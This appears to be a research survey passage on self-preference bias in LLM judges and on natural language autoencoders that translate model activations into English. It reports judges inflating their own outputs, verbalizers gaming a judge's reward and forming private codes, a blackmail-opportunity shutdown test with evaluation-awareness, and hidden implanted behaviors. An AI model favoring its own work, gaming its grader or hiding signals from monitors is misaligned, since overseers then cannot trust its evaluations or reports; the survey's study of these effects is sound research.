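Suppose a judge answers 12 to a math problem and another model correctly answers 15. If the judge prefers 12, it may be favoring itself, or it may just believe that 12 is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question:

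Excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

Both probabilities come from comparisons with the same better answer. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the data or designs of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant once it was applied.

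The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Picks own inferior answer (%) | Excess (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9 | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

GPT-4 picked another model's inferior summary more often than its own inferior summary, which undermines some of the best-known evidence for self-preference bias. However, the labels in that test came from GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4. Several large open models still favored their own text by about 20 points, which is a serious bias.

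The control only ensures that the substitute and the original are both worse than the same competing answer, so one may be subtly wrong while the other is absurd. Stricter matching, such as using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, gave similar results with more uncertainty.

The control also weakens the case for one proposed remedy, which is to have the judge write out long reasoning before its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen judges more biased.

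### Telling the judge who wrote the text

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. The selections still differed by model, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

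Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge rated its selections highly too. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave almost everything the same rating.

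Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. The real author had no significant effect on the ratings. Six judges both raised their ratings for "own" and lowered them for "another".

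Labels also affected the ratings of full-length research proposals, but less. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 and lowered the rating for feasibility by 0.12.

Self-preference bias is easy to remedy when a separate program runs the judge, because the program can leave out the author. It is harder to remedy when a model reviews its own explanation in the same conversation.

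### Current models and ordinary text

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found clear self-preference in newer models that weren't told which model had written each answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven gave it.

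| Judge | Own answer beats others (%) | Own answer's average rank, by its author | Own answer's average rank, by others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The naive win rate would make Opus look the most biased and the Qwen models look only modestly biased. The difference in ranks corrects this, but it can understate a judge's bias when the other judges already rank its text highly. They put Opus's text near second place, so Opus could raise it by only about one place. Its difference of +0.97 is nearly the maximum, so it doesn't show that Opus is fairer than Sol.

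Naming the authors reduced the average difference by 0.09 places, whereas in Chae and colleagues' study, labeling work as the judge's own raised its ratings. A label such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" may have less effect than "your own selection" because the judge has to recognize the name as its own.

Holding the answer fixed doesn't rule out a difference in standards. A judge that scores detailed sourcing highly and writes heavily sourced answers will favor its own answers even if authorship has no effect on its verdict. That would be consistent with Chae and colleagues' null result, since their selections had no prose. It is still an unfair advantage when comparing models if the other judges, or physicians, don't share the standard. Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished their physician check, so it is unclear whose standard is better.

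### Does the bias survive in yes-or-no verdicts?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied something closer to claim checking. Twelve models judged one output at a time against separate criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer. Some criteria had a definite answer that code could check, such as whether a text contained commas (IFEval) or whether a program passed a particular test (LiveCodeBench). The measure is a ratio:

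Ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The numerator and denominator are each a value of f, the false-acceptance rate in the judge error formula.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of the differences were small and uncertain. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it looks. GPT-5 was right on 97% of its verdicts and rarely passed failing outputs from any model, so its ratio is large partly because the denominator is small.

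Strong models also make subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, provides another control, with a majority vote of five models as the standard instead of code. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed by that standard, GPT-5 passed itself 1.46 times as often as it passed Claude.

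Overall, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of nearly 5 points out of 100 on HealthBench, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 11. Criteria about communication or emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. On IFEval, pairwise judging was more biased than yes-or-no verdicts. Narrow, factual questions therefore seem to reduce self-preference, but they don't eliminate it.

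Familiarity doesn't fully explain these results. Even among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the average ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.48. It was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't, which fits Panickssery and colleagues' account better.

These judges saw the whole output, including its style. Claim checking usually removes the style, and some evidence suggests that this reduces self-preference. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B (before instruction training) fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

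Adding a human-written reference doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models score their own and one another's image captions, with and without human captions as references. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each caption writer's quality, they found that all 12 judges favored their own captions in both conditions. References lowered GPT-4o's self-preference score from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. In one case, Gemini gave its own caption a perfect score although the caption mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. The judges gave each caption a single overall score, so they didn't have to check that detail.

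A judge that sees only an atomic claim and a reference can't favor an author directly, because identically worded claims look the same whichever model wrote them. But different models can make different kinds of false claims. A model is likely to make mistakes that it would rate as plausible, so it may accept them when it is the judge, especially if it relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

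*Verification Mirage* (2026) examined 7,200 verdicts on answers to questions about medical images and found that models were more willing to accept their own answers than other models' answers. On average, this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. By contrast, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when software had confirmed that the corrections were right, and found little or no sign that they did.

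None of these experiments had judges check atomic claims from their own and other models' explanations against a reference, so the size of the bias in that task is unknown. If a judge accepts its own false claims more readily than other models', the scores of its weakest explanations will rise the most, because those explanations contain the most false claims.

### Judges from other families

Using a judge that isn't among the models under test removes direct self-preference, but a judge closely related to one of them may be nearly as biased. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 marked failing solutions from its relative GPT-oss-120B as correct about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored the two answers from their own family by an average of 1.27 places, though this figure includes each judge's preference for its own answer.

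A judge from a different company can still favor the text it scores. Koyama and colleagues found that models built on Qwen tended to favor one another, even when other organizations had developed them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favored each other, but outsiders can't establish why without knowing their training data.

A judge from an unrelated model family is still the sensible default. If researchers compare models from every major family, there may be no such judge, and a panel of judges is the next option.

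### Panels of judges

Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of each member's bias. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's outputs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

They attribute the improvement mainly to including accurate judges in the panel. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average bias of the panel's members rather than the bias of the panel's vote, and it associates higher accuracy with more bias.

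Koyama and colleagues trained a weighted panel of five models on human ratings of captions. The panel's preference for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o itself. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one dataset and slightly less well on another, but it needed five models instead of one.

Majority votes work best when judges make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

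Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. A common shared mistake was to call something a contradiction when it wasn't, which would directly affect claim checking. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that its ten judges are worth 3.51 votes, even when they are unanimous.

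Running one model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised a small Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining judges from different model families didn't make their errors independent, at least when all the judges had the same prompt.

A panel should not let judges vote on explanations from their own model family. In Ansari and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth when all eight judges' rankings are included. Excluding each judge's ranking of its own answer worsens Sol's average rank from 4.3 to 4.7 and drops it to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. The other GPT judge is still on the panel, so even this result may be biased in Sol's favor.

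Removing panel members to avoid self-preference means that different judges score different explanations, and some judges are stricter than others. If enough unrelated models are available, it is better to use the same outside panel for every explanation. Otherwise, researchers can adjust for each judge's average severity. Neither approach replaces human labels, because panel members can share a mistake and agree on the wrong verdict.

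## Explanations of a model's internal activations

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. These numbers hold much of what the model has computed about the text so far, but people can't read them, and nothing records the computation in words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to put activations into English. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation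 is to the original. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Anthropic's NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The formula doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalize the verbalizer for departing from that style.

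Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction of an activation from a description shows only that the description is enough to identify the activation. The description might still be false, just as the nickname "Tiny" can pick out the tallest man in the room.

### Anthropic's own check for false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew that their NLAs' explanations contain fabricated details, and they looked for patterns in the fabrications. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each explanation and compare them with the text.

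Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. For example, the NLA correctly gave the theme of a passage about Korean historical records but also named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it had come up at earlier tokens too. Neighboring activations have a lot in common, though, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent readings.

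They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, even though training should gradually remove them if the reconstructor relies more on true claims.

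Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA explanations for themes and checking important findings by other methods. Their analysis covers only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model is thinking, which are the main reason to want an NLA.

### Mostly unsupported, yet informative

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They used one judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for several separate tasks and gave it only the information each task required.

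To check claims, the judge sees the explanation and the text that the model had read up to that point. It splits the explanation into atomic claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. It has to quote the exact passage behind every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict, which makes it harder to accept a claim from background knowledge alone. Two measures come out of this:

Assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported claims) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported claims)

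Confabulated token coverage = tokens in contradicted or unsupported claims / all tokens in the explanation

Assertion risk is 1 minus precision. It excludes predictions about upcoming text and claims about the model's hidden computation, because these can't be checked against the source text. Token coverage gives a long false claim more weight than a short one.

The judge gets the explanation and a multiple-choice question about the text, but not the text itself. This measures what a reader can learn from the explanation. The questions cover 12 properties, such as the text's topic, sentiment and tense, and whether a certain name appears in it.

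| Model that the NLA explains | Assertion risk (%) | Confabulated token coverage (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 82.7 |

More than three quarters of the claims fail in every NLA, and the best one has 23.7% of its claims supported. The verdicts are all automated, so the exact figures could be off, but judge error is unlikely to change the finding that most claims are unsupported. Even if the judge had wrongly rejected three in ten of the claims that the text supports and accepted no unsupported ones, the corrected figure for the best NLA would be only 34%.

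In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, an explanation is this wrong but still useful. The source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader can tell from the explanation that the source text is in English, concerns one man and gives his real name.

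Suppose the judge splits this into four claims, one that the text gives a man's real name and three with the wrong names. Each wrong name lowers precision, and assertion risk is 75%. A reader asked about the text's language, its pronouns or whether it mentions a person would still get every answer right, because none of these questions depends on the names.

A false detail can also be informative. "Tracy Ellzell" is the wrong name, but it indicates that the text has a full name at that point. And answering a multiple-choice question is easier than writing a free description, because the reader only has to rule out the other options, and some of the questions have just two options.

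Lek and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with 658 pairs of similar texts that give opposite answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share nearly all their words, and an explanation that mentions only the lending of a book doesn't help the judge tell who lent it. Without an explanation, the judge had a 50% chance of being right. With explanations from NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, its typical probability for the right answer rose to between 68% and 82%, going by their figures for the average gain. The explanations do carry some specific information, but much less reliably than the first table might suggest.

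In these retrained NLAs, assertion risk rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. Better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful in either case.

Lek and colleagues suspect that claims fail because of how explanations are rewarded. The standard reconstructor makes a single guess at the activation, so an explanation that rules out some possibilities without changing the average guess gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for narrowing the whole range of possible activations. On three models, it lowered assertion risk from 78–84% to 61–73%, so most claims still fail. The reader's accuracy on the questions about the text barely changed.

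### Using the judge's verdicts as a reward

A more direct approach is to reward the verbalizer for true claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) did this with NLAs for a small model, Qwen3-8B, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

To measure the result, Opus splits each explanation into claims about the text, claims about what comes next and claims that nobody can check. It then grades the claims about the text:

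Claim accuracy = correct claims / (correct + incorrect claims)

The denominator excludes uncheckable claims, whereas Lek and colleagues count unsupported claims as failures, so the two papers' figures can't be compared directly.

During training, the judge sees the text, four continuations sampled from the model and a shuffled batch of explanations. It gives each explanation a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims, and the verbalizer receives:

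Reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.0213, so that the judge's scores accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

The first attempt applied this kind of supervision from start to finish. False claims became rarer, but mainly because the explanations became vague. For example, one test text announces a Korean language program's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The supervised NLA produced "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting". This description is less likely to be wrong, but it would fit thousands of other texts.

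The scoring instructions printed in the paper address this problem by directing the judge to give almost no credit for vague statements that are technically true and the most credit for specific, correct claims. But an instruction like this can still favor vagueness, because it also penalizes errors heavily. Suppose a correct detail gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a vague remark gains 0. Adding a detail raises the expected score only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. A verbalizer that gets a quarter of its details right loses 1.25 points on average for each one it includes, so it scores higher by leaving them out. A writer scored on precision has the same incentive to say less.

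Bazzani and Mossing then trained for 500 iterations without the judge and added its reward only for a final 50. Claim accuracy rose substantially, while Opus's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Most likely, 50 iterations are enough to remove some habitual errors but too few to change the whole style. If so, a longer final phase would bring the vagueness back. They don't report how accuracy and vagueness change with the length of this phase.

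Opus both gave the reward and measured the improvement. A verbalizer trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to make the false claims that judge tends to accept, raising the false-acceptance rate f without making the text more accurate. A second judge from another model family, or a few hundred human labels for explanations from before and after the final phase, would show how much of the gain is real.

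### Is the source text the right reference?

All of these scores count a claim as a mistake if it is missing from the text. But an NLA describes an activation, which may contain conclusions that the model drew from the text. An explanation that correctly reported such a conclusion would lose points for it.

There is good evidence that a model's activations can contain information that the model can't, or won't, give when asked about the text. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts by people of known age, book excerpts of known date and English essays by writers with known first languages, and removed every document that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name the writer's age group, the period or the first language, either from the document or from NLA explanations of its own activations while reading it. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost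 all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

A judge that checks claims against the source text might well reject "the writer's first language is Korean", but this depends partly on the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at inferring these facts from the documents alone, so the text contained clues that a strong enough reader could use. If a claim counts as supported whenever a careful reader would think it very likely, a strong judge could accept many inferences that a weak judge would reject.

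Other information comes from the model's training instead of the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, yet their explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. This also counts against the common suspicion that the verbalizer merely rewrites nearby text, because the fine-tuned models had learned never to write the word, although their hints may have helped.

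The judge's reward in Bazzani and Mossing's final training phase may even have suppressed this kind of information. One of their tests artificially adds a concept to the model's activations, but not to the text, and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The NLAs became worse at this test after the final phase, which was the only clear loss that Bazzani and Mossing found. If the reward had taught the verbalizer to leave out whatever the text doesn't contain, that would explain the loss, but they didn't test this explanation.

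The objection is right about some claims, but it doesn't account for most of the failures. Lek and colleagues had already excluded claims about hidden computation and upcoming text, and a false name like Kristopher Ellis is not a subtle inference. When an explanation attributes a quotation to a passage, the quotation should be checked against that passage.

There is also direct evidence that many of the details are missing from the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained simple classifiers to read information from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. After a correction for chance, the classifiers recovered the general subject in about 18% of cases and specific facts in about 6%. A verbalizer can't read a name from an activation that doesn't contain it, so it presumably makes up a plausible one.

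Claims about the model's own thinking need a different reference, because the source text can't confirm or refute them. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it had the opportunity to blackmail him. Opus declined without mentioning any suspicion of a test, but the NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

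Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims by changing the conditions. Explanations mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often when the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Šekrst and Geld reply that something in the model evidently tracks the difference between tests and real use, but that it needn't be a belief about being tested. A state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would respond to the same changes in the same way. That seems right, so "the model represents signs of a test here" has better support than "the model believes it is being tested".

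The model's behavior can serve as a reference too. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong with the square but right without it, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, it didn't know the answer. A judge then had to tell which case had occurred using only the NLA explanation. What Qwen did without the square determines the correct judgment, so the test doesn't depend on what the text states. Scores on the test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training iterations, while reconstruction continued to improve.

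### Changing one claim at a time

Claim-flipping tests avoid the source text by asking whether the reconstructor needs a claim. A researcher changes a single claim to a false alternative, runs the reconstructor again and measures how much worse the rebuilt activation is. Dingeto uses these formulas:

r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Drop = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with one claim changed)

Here c is the similarity between the reconstructed activation and the real one, and c₀ is the average similarity to unrelated activations, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold.

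Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose explanations averaged an r of 0.84. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are too low because the test often misses content that is there. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it detects specific claims at the same rate, the true share is about 0.021 / 0.28, or 7.5%. Even then, the reconstruction would hardly depend on any individual detail.

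*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the test to compare an activation's own explanation with a rival text. The reconstructor processes both texts, and the one that gives the closer reconstruction wins. When the rivals were explanations of other conversations, the activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were copies of that explanation with one claim altered, it won 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

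In one example, the rival only changes "trademark" to "copyright". Such changes increased the reconstruction error, an angle between two activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording the explanation without changing its claims increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The reconstructor is therefore far more sensitive to wording than to whether a particular claim is true.

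The contest's weakness is that Denamganaï treats the NLA's own explanation as true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released NLA for the same model failed when checked against the text. In many of Denamganaï's pairs, the original claim may have been false before it was altered. The contest would then compare two false claims, and a result near 50% would not be surprising. Rerunning it only on claims that the source text supports would better test whether the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones.

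The LessWrong post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* seems at first to contradict both studies. Its author trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B and had a judge check the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations. The judge found no support in the text for about 90% of these details. But replacing all of these details with others of the same kind, such as "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the general content and keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072.

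The results are compatible because the author replaced all the details at once, while Dingeto changed one at a time. NLA explanations often repeat themselves, so when one mention of a detail changes, the reconstructor can still use the others. A wrong name can also be close enough to help, as "Bing Maps" would be for a text about another mapping service. Details can therefore matter a lot as a group even though most are false and hardly any matter alone.

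The author then added a reward for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also occur in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. An explanation can still attach a false statement to a real name from the text. But the reward takes little compute and needs no judge, and the results give some reason to think that the verbalizer can replace false details with real ones without hurting the reconstruction.

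Dingeto also found that false claims can pass the flip test. In experiments with short artificial stories whose contents were known exactly, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs of standard training. The reconstructor had learned to rely on particular false wordings to rebuild the activations. Dingeto exposed the codes with a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

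Denamganaï looked for private codes in the released Qwen NLA by having another model reword its explanations, and found that the rewording did little damage. But the rewording kept every claim, so it would also have kept a false name used as a signal.

A flip test therefore can't replace checking claims against a reference, because it measures what the reconstructor uses, not what is true. It is more useful when combined with that check. If a claim is false according to the text and the reconstruction depends on it, the explanation is communicating something other than its plain meaning, and neither test alone would reveal that.

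### Descriptions of what fine-tuning changed

Researchers who train models to describe the effects of their own fine-tuning have a simpler reference, because they implanted the change themselves. They mostly grade each description as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to rate, on a five-point scale, how closely a description matches the hidden topic or news headline that a model was trained on. In *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an investigating agent makes ten predictions about each of 56 models with a hidden behavior. The method succeeds if any prediction captures the behavior, which happened 59% of the time. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) allows 100 attempts per model, and at least one was right for 16% of implanted behaviors and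 2% of implanted facts. Rules like these resemble recall with a single reference claim, and they don't penalize nine false predictions if the tenth is right. *Introspection Adapters* comes closer to claim-level recall in a test on a model with 52 known behaviors, of which the model reported 16, or 31%. It doesn't give the matching precision, so an auditor can't tell how many of the behaviors the model reports are false.
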